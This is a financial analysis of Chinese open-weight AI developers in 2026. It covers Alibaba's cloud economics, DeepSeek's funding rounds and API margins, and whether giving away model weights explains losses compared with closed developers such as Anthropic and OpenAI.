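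At HK$156 a share, MiniMax is worth about $7 billion, a seventh of Moonshot's latest valuation. Like Zhipu, it may have to repay its convertible bonds in cash, because their conversion price of HK$335 is more than twice the current share price. MiniMax's repayment would be about $830 million in 2027.

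## Alibaba and DeepSeek: open weights paid for by another business

Alibaba and DeepSeek publish some of the world's most widely used open-weight models, but neither has had to rely on revenue from them. Alibaba makes most of its profit from online shopping and also runs a large cloud business. DeepSeek ran on money from its founder's hedge fund for its first three years. In 2026, both companies sharply increased their spending on computing, and DeepSeek took money from outside investors for the first time.

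### What Joe Tsai meant by "We don't make money from AI"

When Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, spoke to students, the business school's associate dean, Tang Heiwai, asked him how the company made money by being so generous with its Qwen models. Tsai replied, "We don't make money from AI, that's the answer."

Tsai was talking about the models themselves. People can download Qwen for free, but they need computers to run it, which Alibaba rents out. According to Alibaba Cloud, Tsai said at a 2026 summit in Dubai that companies that only develop models struggle to charge for open ones, while companies such as Alibaba and Google also sell cloud computing. In Alibaba Group's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*, he says Alibaba earns money from customers who train, develop and run their own models on its machines.

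A company that runs Qwen on Amazon's cloud or in its own offices may never pay Alibaba anything. But Alibaba earns money when a customer rents Alibaba's machines to run Kimi or a DeepSeek model, so its cloud business can grow even if Qwen loses users to other models.

Qwen's downloads are therefore a poor measure of Alibaba's income. Qwen had nearly one billion downloads when Tsai made his remark and three billion in August, according to Fortune (2026). One developer may download the same model many times.

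### Alibaba's cloud revenue and spending

Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 53% in the September quarter of 2026, to 61 billion yuan ($9.1 billion). The June figures in the table come from Alibaba's results announcement, *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after paying for equipment and buildings.

| Billion yuan | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
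| Cloud revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Cloud growth from a year earlier | 45% | 53% |
| Group operating profit | 15.2 | 29.1 |
| Group net profit | 10.4 | 64.4 |
| Group adjusted net profit | 20.7 | 19.9 |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |

Alibaba's cloud revenue from AI-related products was 17.9 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) in the September quarter, more than double the year-earlier figure for the thirteenth quarter in a row (程, 2026, *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*). That is about $10.7 billion a year, more than ten times Moonshot's annualized revenue in August. The two figures measure different things, because Alibaba's customers include AI laboratories that rent computing power to train and run their own models.

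The cloud business made an adjusted profit before interest, tax and amortization of about 8.8 billion yuan, or 14.5% of its revenue. Alibaba's capital spending in the same quarter was 50.5 billion yuan, up 60%, according to 陈's *阿里最新财报* (2026). Alibaba attributes the increase mainly to AI infrastructure, including more expensive chip components. The company spreads each server's cost over the years it expects to use it, so most of this spending will reduce profits in later quarters.

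The e-commerce group earned 38.9 billion yuan on the same measure, more than four times as much as the cloud. E-commerce is therefore still paying for much of the cloud's expansion, although Tsai describes the cloud as the business that earns money from open models. Even together, the two businesses didn't bring in enough cash to cover the expansion. Alibaba had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of June, enough for about three years at the September quarter's rate of outflow. Its chief financial officer, Xu Hong, said the company wanted to return to positive free cash flow as soon as possible.

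### What Alibaba loses on its models

Since the June quarter, Alibaba has reported its model laboratory and the Qwen consumer and office apps as one segment, called AI labs and applications. The segment's revenue rose 51% to 4.4 billion yuan in the September quarter, according to 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026). Its loss also grew, according to SmartArena's *Alibaba zvýšila štvrťročné tržby o 10 %, cloud o 53 %* (2026).

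The other segments' results allow a rough estimate of that loss. E-commerce and cloud together earned about 47.7 billion yuan, but the whole group earned only 32.6 billion, so everything else, including smaller businesses and head-office costs, lost about 15 billion. If AI labs and applications accounted for half of that, the segment lost 1.7 yuan for every yuan of revenue, compared with Zhipu's adjusted loss of 2.1 yuan in the first half of the year.

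Tsai's remark therefore seems to be literally true of the part of Alibaba that makes Qwen. But the segment's loss includes the cost of running and promoting free apps and of developing models that Alibaba keeps closed, so it doesn't measure the cost of open weights.

### Alibaba's stake in Moonshot

Alibaba also profits from open-weight models as a shareholder in Moonshot. Every 10% of Moonshot that it owns would be worth $5 billion at the October valuation, more than Alibaba's operating profit for the September quarter ($4.3 billion).

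Investment gains can make Alibaba's results hard to interpret. Dobler (2026), in *Alibabas Cloud-Umsatz wächst um 53 Prozent*, reports a net profit of 64.4 billion yuan for the September quarter, much of it from investment gains. Adjusted profit was 19.9 billion yuan, 92% higher than a year earlier but well below the 26.6 billion that analysts had expected.

### Which Qwen models are open

Alibaba no longer publishes the weights of all its main models. In September 2025 it released its first model with more than a trillion parameters and kept the weights private. In 2026 it launched three closed models in one week, including Qwen3.6-Plus, mainly for programming, and Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, images, audio and video. Digital Today reported that customers could use the three only through Alibaba's cloud and chatbot website. Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni's predecessor,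 Qwen3-Omni.

Alibaba explained the change for the Omni series by citing download figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, which showed that Omni was less popular with developers than other Qwen models. This is a weak reason for keeping Omni closed, since Alibaba had already trained it and publishing the weights would have cost little. Low popularity also doesn't explain why Qwen3.6-Plus is closed, because programming is one of the most popular uses of open models.

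A more likely reason is that a closed model brings customers to Alibaba's cloud and an open one may not. Smaller open models can still attract developers, who may later pay for a stronger model that only Alibaba sells. If Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max, its new 2.4-trillion-parameter model, closed like its first trillion-parameter model, users will have to buy access from Alibaba. Moonshot instead publishes its largest models and uses the licence to charge the companies that host them.

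### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with mathematical models. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research and computing for three years, and in 2024 Liang said the company had no plans to raise money. DeepSeek could therefore charge very little for its models and give its chatbot away without convincing investors that it would ever make a profit.

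Until August 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, its best model. Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3, 17 times as much. V4-Pro uses about half as many parameters per token as K3, so computing costs explain only a small part of the price difference.

Low prices led some observers to suspect that High-Flyer was subsidizing every answer. DeepSeek's own figures from early 2025 point the other way.

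### The serving costs DeepSeek published in 2025

On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek published figures for one day of running its R1 model and the older, cheaper V3. It used an average of about 227 machines, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the machines cost $87,072 for the day.

DeepSeek then calculated how much it would have earned if every user had paid R1's standard prices.

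| Type of token | Tokens in one day | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,900 |
| **Total** | **776 billion** | | **about $562,000** |

Subtracting the cost of the machines leaves a theoretical profit of about $475,000, which is 545% of that cost and 84.5% of revenue. The 545% is not a gross margin, which can't exceed 100%. By the formula used earlier for K3, the machines cost about $0.52 per million output tokens if reading the input cost nothing.

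DeepSeek said its real income was much lower because V3 was priced lower than R1, the website and app were free, and API customers got a discount at night. The calculation also left out salaries and training costs.

DeepSeek's revenue for all of 2025 was only about 48 million yuan ($7 million), judging by The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. That is about $19,000 a day, roughly a thirtieth of the theoretical figure and less than a quarter of the machine cost in the example. Prices and use changed during the year, so the comparison is rough, but DeepSeek clearly gave away most of its answers.

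### DeepSeek's finances in 2026

The figures are unaudited and come from The Information's report on 26 August, which cited two people who knew DeepSeek's finances. DeepSeek was raising money at the time. 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) summarizes the figures in Chinese.

| Million yuan | 2025 | January–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About 48 | 475 |
| Net loss | 935 | 715 |
| Average net loss per month | 78 | 102 |
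| Spending on AI infrastructure | About 1,200 | About 11,000 |

DeepSeek's monthly loss grew by about 30%. *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* (张) describes the loss as narrowing, but that compares seven months with twelve. The loss did shrink relative to revenue, from about 20 yuan for each yuan of revenue to 1.5, a lower ratio than Zhipu's or MiniMax's in the first half of 2026.

DeepSeek's gross margin on API sales was 82.9%, close to the 84.5% in its theoretical example. This was before it raised prices in August, so High-Flyer wasn't subsidizing API customers, at least not the direct cost of serving them. Zhipu's cloud business, which sells a similar product, had a margin of 24.6% in the first half of the year. The two companies may count costs differently, for example when the same machines serve customers during the day and train models at night.

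The overall gross margin was only 44.6%. If nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue came from the API, its other activities cost about 180 million yuan more than they earned in those seven months. The free chatbot probably accounted for most of that loss.

DeepSeek's infrastructure spending was 23 times its revenue. Its loss of 715 million yuan was far smaller than this spending, probably because it bought many of the chips instead of renting them and will count their cost over several years. But DeepSeek needs the cash when it buys the chips, so the loss greatly understates how much money it needed.

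### The August price increase

On 17 August DeepSeek raised its API prices and began charging twice as much at peak times as off-peak. V4-Pro's output price rose from $0.87 per million tokens to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 off-peak. The output price of V4-Flash, a smaller model, rose from 2 yuan per million tokens to 9 yuan at peak times and 4.5 yuan off-peak.

The lower off-peak price encourages customers to use machines that would otherwise stand idle. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, at $10, now costs 2.5 times as much as V4-Pro at peak times and five times as much off-peak.

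DeepSeek's annualized revenue was $400–500 million in mid-July and about $1 billion in September. Higher prices alone could account for most or all of that increase, and customers may even have used fewer tokens. Revenue from January to July averaged only about $120 million annualized. If that average and the mid-July figure are both right, DeepSeek must have earned most of its January–July revenue near the end of that period.

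### Why DeepSeek took outside money

DeepSeek began losing researchers while it still had money. Its technical report on V4, published in April 2026, marks ten of almost 300 authors as having left. Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first large model, went to Tencent, and Guo Daya, a central researcher on R1, reportedly joined ByteDance.

DeepSeek's employees had share options, but nobody outside the company had ever valued the shares. A researcher had to weigh options of unknown value against a cash offer from a much larger company. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) cites a CNBC report that staff departures persuaded DeepSeek to raise money. Liang told investors that keeping the team stable was the one interest the company couldn't compromise on.

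The first round, which closed on 16 June, valued DeepSeek at about 350 billion yuan, not counting a new pool of staff options worth about 17.5 billion yuan at that price. Liang, the founder, supplied about two-fifths of the 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) raised and was still the largest single source of money. Most outside investors bought in through a partnership that he manages.

Computing was the other reason. High-Flyer could support DeepSeek when it spent 1.2 billion yuan on infrastructure in a year, but DeepSeek then spent nine times as much in seven months. It was also planning a data centre in Inner Mongolia that would use about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The centre would hold at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, which alone would cost at least 40 billion yuan ($6 billion) at the September price of more than 250,000 yuan each.

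Hedge fund money was enough for DeepSeek while the company was small and efficient. Its high API margin shows that it was efficient, but revenue of only a few hundred million yuan can't pay for a gigawatt of computing, however little each answer costs. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes DeepSeek's change from a hedge fund's project into a company that depends on outside capital.

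### How the second round ended

The $7.4 billion in China Money Network's headline is DeepSeek's target for a second funding round, and happens to match the amount it raised in June. Talks began in mid-July with a target of at least 10 billion yuan. At the end of the month DeepSeek told investors to wait, reportedly because Liang was unhappy about leaks from the first round. It resumed talks in August with a target of 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan ($74 billion).

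Investors offered far more than DeepSeek had asked for. By 6 October, the company had commitments for at least 80 billion yuan, and the round closed on 22 October at about 100 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts the final amount at about 105.5 billion yuan and the post-money valuation at 615.5 billion ($91.7 billion). These figures imply a pre-money valuation of 510 billion, slightly higher than the reported 500 billion.

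Tencent and the battery maker CATL invested the most, about 10 billion yuan each. China Mobile, which had also invested in Moonshot, joined the round. Alibaba did not invest in either of DeepSeek's rounds. The new investors' partnership owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. Liang held more than 75% after the first round, so he should still own more than 60% unless he sold shares.

DeepSeek kept publishing its work while it raised the money. On 20 October, two days before the round closed, it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models. DeepInfer works on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and competitors can use it to bring their serving costs closer to DeepSeek's.

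The two rounds brought in more than 150 billion yuan (about $23 billion), over three times what Moonshot raised between December and July. DeepSeek can't quickly turn all of it into computing power. Huawei could initially supply only about 16,000 of the 160,000 chips planned for Inner Mongolia, and a memory shortage had raised the chips' price by 20–50% in two months.

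## Does giving the weights away cause the losses?

Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek, which all publish the weights of their main models, each lost more than they earned in 2026. In July 2026, Business Insider argued that open weights were proving to be a "terrible business". But developers that keep their weights private have lost money too, so judging the effect of open weights requires comparing what the open companies lost with what they would have lost with closed models.

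### The July argument

Business Insider compared open-weight AI with open-source software. Red Hat built a large business on the free Linux operating system, and IBM bought the company for $34 billion. Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, so margins rise as sales grow. A language model, however, uses chips and electricity for every answer, which is why Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers days after launching K3.

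The article quoted two analysts. Bhatia, of the investment bank William Blair, said that open-weight developers, unlike Red Hat, don't earn much from support, services and enterprise editions. They mainly sell inference, and customers will buy that from whoever runs the computers most efficiently, which usually isn't the developer. A Barclays analyst, just back from studying the industry in China, said that open models added to a price war there and made long-term profits less certain.

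The cost of each answer can't explain a difference between open and closed developers, because both pay it. The point about support is stronger, because Zhipu's on-premise work was much like Red Hat's business, and Zhipu cut it back even though it had a higher margin than cloud sales.

Business Insider also noted that Zhipu's shares had fallen more than 40% in a month and MiniMax's more than 50%, while shares in Alibaba, which rents out computers, had risen about 13%. Fortune (2026) linked a 40% fall in Zhipu's shares over two days to K3's launch. Investors may have decided that Moonshot had a better model, which would have hurt Zhipu whether or not either company published its weights.

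### Dividing up the loss

Publishing the weights may directly reduce a developer's revenue, because other companies can host its models. The developer's costs for research and training, serving customers, and sales and administration don't follow directly from publishing the weights.

Research is by far the largest cost at both listed companies. Zhipu's research spending in 2025 was about equal to its adjusted loss, as was MiniMax's in the first half of 2026. The match is partly a coincidence, since the adjusted losses leave out share-based pay. But keeping the weights closed wouldn't have made the research any cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies, found that final training runs used less than half of each company's research computing. The rest went to work such as experiments, which closed developers need too.

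Nobody has measured how much revenue Zhipu missed in 2025 by giving its weights away. A generous guess is that other companies earned as much from GLM as Zhipu did, and that Zhipu could have had all of that money at no extra cost. Its revenue would then have doubled, but it would still have lost about $390 million, based on press figures of an almost $500 million loss on $107 million in revenue. Based on the more exact loss in its accounts, it would have lost $366 million.

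The table also shows less generous versions. All of them assume that other companies sold $108 million worth of GLM.

| Assumption about Zhipu in 2025 | Extra profit | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | – | $474 million |
| Hosts pay Zhipu 30% of their GLM sales | $32 million | $442 million |
| Zhipu makes those sales itself, at its 41% gross margin | $44 million | $430 million |
| Zhipu makes those sales itself, at no extra cost | $108 million | $366 million |

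A 30% share of hosts' sales would have covered Zhipu's whole loss only if hosts had sold about $1.6 billion worth of GLM, 15 times Zhipu's own revenue. The Chinese market was too small for that. ByteDance's cloud business handled 49.5% of the language-model tokens on China's public clouds in 2025 and earned about $221 million from selling access to models, according to *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, 张's summary of an Epoch AI report. If the other clouds charged the same per token, the entire market was worth about $450 million. Even if Zhipu had collected all of it, including what customers paid for other developers' models, it would not quite have broken even.

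That figure excludes foreign hosts and companies that ran GLM themselves, but many of those users would have gone to another free model if Zhipu had charged them. The sales Zhipu missed by giving its weights away therefore explain little of its 2025 loss.

### Why DeepSeek is harder to judge

Doubling DeepSeek's revenue may be far too small a correction. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, 张 reports.

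DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan from January to July 2026. If that was 8% of what customers spent on its models, they spent about 5.9 billion yuan in total, and almost 5.5 billion of it went to other companies. A share of about 13% of those companies' sales of DeepSeek models would have covered DeepSeek's net loss of 715 million yuan. A 30% share, the most Moonshot has asked for, would have turned the loss into a profit of more than 900 million yuan.

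The 8% is a rough estimate and probably describes a particular period or group of customers. DeepSeek's annualized revenue was about $1 billion in September. Dividing that by 8% gives $12.5 billion, which is more than the combined model revenue of China's six leading developers, so the share had probably risen by then.

DeepSeek also probably couldn't have kept most of these customers with a closed model. Business Insider noted that most Western companies avoid Chinese developers' own services because of data security. They can use DeepSeek's model because an American company will host it. Some Chinese customers chose DeepSeek because it was free to install. DeepSeek could have asked hosts for a share through its licence, as Moonshot did with K3, without closing the model.

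The reported loss also excludes most of DeepSeek's 11 billion yuan of infrastructure spending. Even the 30% share would have paid for only about 15% of that spending. Free hosting may therefore explain the loss, but it explains much less of DeepSeek's need for outside money.

### What hosts did to GLM-5.3-Flash

Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3-Flash is the clearest example of hosts taking a developer's customers. Zhipu put the model on OpenRouter on 26 August 2026 and published the weights at the same time. Other companies began selling it within hours. There were 12 of them by the next day and 26 by 15 September. Eight of the 26 charged less than Zhipu.

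| GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter | At launch | 20 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Competing hosts | 0 | 26 |
| Zhipu's share of tokens | 88% | 22% |
| Zhipu's daily tokens (launch = 100) | 100 | 30 |
| All hosts' daily tokens (launch = 100) | 100 | 117 |

Demand for the model grew by 17%, so the customers Zhipu lost went to other sellers of the same model. Epoch found that a developer's share of the tokens generally falls sharply when it charges more than the cheapest host.

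Part of the fall may have come from Zhipu's own pricing. It launched the model at half price, and the discount ended on 9 September, according to a notice on OpenRouter's *Z.ai* page. Zhipu's customers could avoid the increase by getting the same model elsewhere, whereas a closed developer's customers would have to pay the full price or switch models.

OpenRouter exaggerates the effect because it is designed to make switching easy. A company that has built GLM into its software through Zhipu's own API has to sign up with a new host and change its code to switch. GLM-5.3-Flash is also a small, cheap model, while far fewer companies have the machines to run K3. Most of the first hosts to sell K3 charged the same as Moonshot.

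The example still supports Bhatia's argument that developers have little control over inference sales, but it is weaker evidence about losses. At its cloud margin, Zhipu lost about $25 that could have funded research for each $100 of sales that moved to another host, or more if its machines then stood idle.

### Open rivals and everyone's prices

The doubling test's most serious weakness is that it holds prices fixed. Open weights let many hosts sell the same model, which pushes its price down towards the cost of running it, and developers of similar models have to respond. Zhipu would have faced this pressure from DeepSeek's cheap models even if it had never published GLM's weights.

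Prices in China are low. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenRouter's analysts put the prices of Chinese open models 60% to 90% below those of the leading American ones. A standard task costs between $0.04 and $0.50 on most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on Anthropic's most expensive model, according to figures from the research firm Rhodium Group in 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026).

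Gross margins give a plausible upper limit on how much these prices add to the losses. Rhodium puts Anthropic's gross margin at about 65%, Zhipu's at 26% and MiniMax's at 18%. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu had revenue of 954 million yuan and spent 702 million serving its customers. To reach a 65% margin on the same work, it would have needed revenue of about 2 billion yuan, which means charging about 2.1 times as much. Its adjusted loss would then have fallen from 1.96 billion yuan to about 910 million.

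The same calculation reduces MiniMax's half-year loss from $293 million to about $136 million, but only if its apps also raise their prices. Nobody can host Talkie, one of those apps, from downloaded weights.

Low prices could therefore account for a little over half of each company's loss, but this assumes, unrealistically, that customers would have bought just as much at more than twice the price and that open weights were the only reason for the low prices. 虎嗅网's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026) attributes the gap in margins mainly to differences in customers. American developers sell to highly profitable software and financial companies, while Chinese developers sell to many manufacturers and wholesalers, which earn less from using AI and are less willing to pay for it. The article also attributes the fall in MiniMax's margin to a price war.

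Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* similarly finds that text models and general assistants, whether open or closed, earn little inside China, and that only video generation earns much there. It also describes demand from abroad as the main source of growth.

Low prices don't always mean low margins. DeepSeek charged a small fraction of Anthropic's price, yet its API margin of about 83% was close to Anthropic's, which 虎嗅网 puts at more than 80%. Zhipu's poor margin is therefore partly due to how efficiently it runs its own models, as well as to competition from hosts.

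### What closed developers lose

Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, has had to disclose its finances for its own stock market listing. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, or about three cents per dollar of revenue, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to $5 billion spent on computing power under short-term deals. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure for the quarter at nearly $10 billion.

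*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the first version of Anthropic's filing showed a net loss of $80.7 billion, almost five times that revenue. Anthropic's operating results are far smaller, so most of the loss is probably an accounting entry like the one that raised MiniMax's 2025 net loss to $1.9 billion.

A year earlier, Anthropic was losing more than it earned. Near the end of 2025, its own "optimistic" projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and the falling value of equipment, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. That projected loss was $1.16 for every dollar of revenue, compared with adjusted losses of $3.17 at MiniMax and $4.40 at Zhipu. In dollars, Anthropic's losses were much larger than theirs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that Anthropic also spent more than ten times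 as much on computing in 2025 as those two companies combined.

Evidence on OpenAI is weaker. Product Impact Pod's *$650 Billion in Capex, $14 Billion in Losses* cites a Fortune report of an internal projection that the company would lose about $14 billion in 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $40 billion in the late summer, so the loss would be about 35 cents per dollar of revenue at that rate, and somewhat more per dollar of full-year revenue. The projection dates from before May and may no longer hold. OpenAI also spent $3.9 billion in a year on answering people who don't pay, a cost unrelated to its weights. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying in 2025.

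| Company | Weights | Period | Loss per dollar of revenue | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2025 | $1.16 | Projected, before interest, tax and depreciation |
| Anthropic | Closed | July–September 2026 | $0.03 | Operating |
| OpenAI | Closed | 2026 | $0.35 or more | Projected, against annualized revenue |
| MiniMax | Main models closed | 2024 | $8.00 | Adjusted |
| MiniMax | Partly open | January–June 2026 | $2.51 | Adjusted |
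| Zhipu | Mostly open | January–June 2026 | $2.06 | Adjusted |

The closed American companies do much better than the open Chinese ones, but they also have far more revenue over which to spread their research costs. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives Rhodium's estimates of annualized revenue as $65 billion for Anthropic, $1.8 billion for Zhipu, $1 billion for Moonshot and $800 million for MiniMax.

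Zhipu's losses could shrink in the same way. If its revenue really reached $1.8 billion a year and its margin and spending stayed at their first-half levels, its operating loss would fall from about 2.25 yuan to about 0.13 yuan per yuan of revenue. Zhipu will almost certainly spend more than it did, but it could still lose much less per yuan of revenue without closing any of its models.

MiniMax provides the only comparison within one company, but its revenue grew so fast after 2024 that the fall in its loss ratio can't be credited to open weights.

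A comparison with a developer outside China would help separate the effect of open weights from that of the Chinese market. Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models, is the obvious candidate, but it is private and doesn't report quarterly results, so its losses can't go in the table. It does have better access to American business customers. In January 2026, *The Economist*'s article *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* cited a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which found that Chinese models made up only about 10% of American companies' use of open models. Most of the companies relied on Meta's or Mistral's models.

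### The five open-weight developers compared

The loss ratios in the table come from different periods and measures, so small differences between them mean little.

| Developer | Who covers the losses | What it sells | What it gives away | Loss relative to revenue | What it hasn't disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Private investors | API access, subscriptions, a share of hosts' sales | Weights of its main models, with conditions for large hosts | Unknown | Profit or loss, gross margin, revenue for 2025 |
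| Zhipu | Shareholders and bondholders | API access, coding subscriptions, installation | Weights of its main GLM models | 2.1 times (adjusted, first half of 2026) | Computing costs within research, income from hosts |
| MiniMax | Shareholders and bondholders | Apps, advertising, API access | Weights of some text and video models | 2.5 times (adjusted, first half of 2026) | Revenue from open models, current margin on each business |
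| Alibaba | Its online shopping business | Cloud computing, access to closed Qwen models | Weights of many Qwen models | About 1.7 times for AI labs and apps (rough estimate, September quarter) | Cost of developing Qwen |
| DeepSeek | The hedge fund, then outside investors | API access, some installation | Weights of its main models, a free chatbot | 1.5 times (net, January–July 2026) | Audited accounts, cost of the free chatbot |

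Alibaba gains from other developers' open weights as well as its own. LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China's AI models really make money* finds that cloud platforms receive most of the revenue from Chinese models, and Alibaba's cloud hosts Zhipu's GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek alongside Qwen. A customer who leaves Zhipu for a cheaper host may well go to Alibaba.

### Usage figures and revenue

Open-weight models are now very popular by some measures but still rare by others. Chinese open models accounted for 4.5% of the tokens businesses used on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 63% by the summer of 2026, according to a report cited by RedMonk. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of global AI use, its customers are mostly developers who compare models and prices, and the figures measure tokens rather than spending. If a model has 60% of the tokens and its only rival charges ten times as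 much per token, the model gets only about 13% of the spending.

Ramp provides payment cards to American companies and can see what they buy with them. Fortune (2026) reported that 6.1% of Ramp customers that bought AI in July paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. The figure counts businesses, so a bank that spends millions counts the same as a shop that spends $50. It also excludes companies that get Kimi through Amazon as part of a larger bill.

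The Menlo survey and the OpenRouter data measure different people at different times, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. The survey covered companies' use and appeared six months before K3. Large companies take longer to approve a new supplier than individual programmers do, and many have rules against Chinese software.

Revenue is better evidence of whether giving the weights away causes the losses. Epoch found that the six leading Chinese developers together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. That gap is far larger than the difference in use on OpenRouter would suggest, partly because other companies can host open-weight models without paying the developers. But the six include Alibaba and ByteDance, whose figures mainly cover sales of model access through their clouds. The small revenue share also doesn't show how much the developers would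 earn with closed models, since some users chose their models only because they were free or cheap.

### Why developers publish weights anyway

RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". The tactic suits companies with something else to sell. Nvidia publishes models because people need chips to run them, and Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) noted that a set of Nvidia chips to run K3 costs several million dollars. IBM sells consulting alongside its free models. Moonshot has no such business, so it has to make money from the model itself.

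Publishing the weights still lets Moonshot reach customers it otherwise couldn't. A Western bank that won't send its files to Beijing can use Kimi on Amazon's computers, and Moonshot's share of that sale reduces its losses.

Outsiders also improve open models at their own expense. They have made more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a US congressional commission on China. Alibaba can learn from the ones whose makers publish their work. The commission also argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories and logistics companies adopt AI, and that this use produces data for better models. That would benefit China's economy, but a factory that runs a free model on its own machines doesn't pay the developer.

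Bhatia thought Chinese developers might also be publishing models with "little regard for near-term profitability", to turn advanced AI into a commodity and weaken American companies. On 30 July, three days after Moonshot published K3's weights, OpenAI cut the API price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of Terra by 20%. In August it temporarily cut the price of Sol by more than 20%. OpenAI may have had reasons other than K3, such as cheaper inference or competition from Anthropic.

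If K3 did force the price cuts, they may also have contributed to Moonshot's own cut in October. A company that drives down the price of AI has to sell its own tokens at the lower price too, and Moonshot has less money than OpenAI to outlast its competitors.

State policy could help companies sustain such losses. Takshashila, an Indian policy institute, argues in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) that China can absorb the research costs by directing capital to the industry, and that it also wants prestige, as well as foreign users for its cloud companies. RedMonk points to an $8 billion national fund for AI. State-backed investors have bought shares in Moonshot and DeepSeek.

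Most of the developers' money has come from elsewhere, though. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025 and 179 billion yuan, including share sales, in the first eight months of 2026, 虎嗅网 reports from Rhodium Group's figures. In Rhodium's *Examining China’s AI Financing*, Tian and Wright expect the state to keep favouring chips over model developers, and conclude that the developers' continued expansion probably depends on the stock market.
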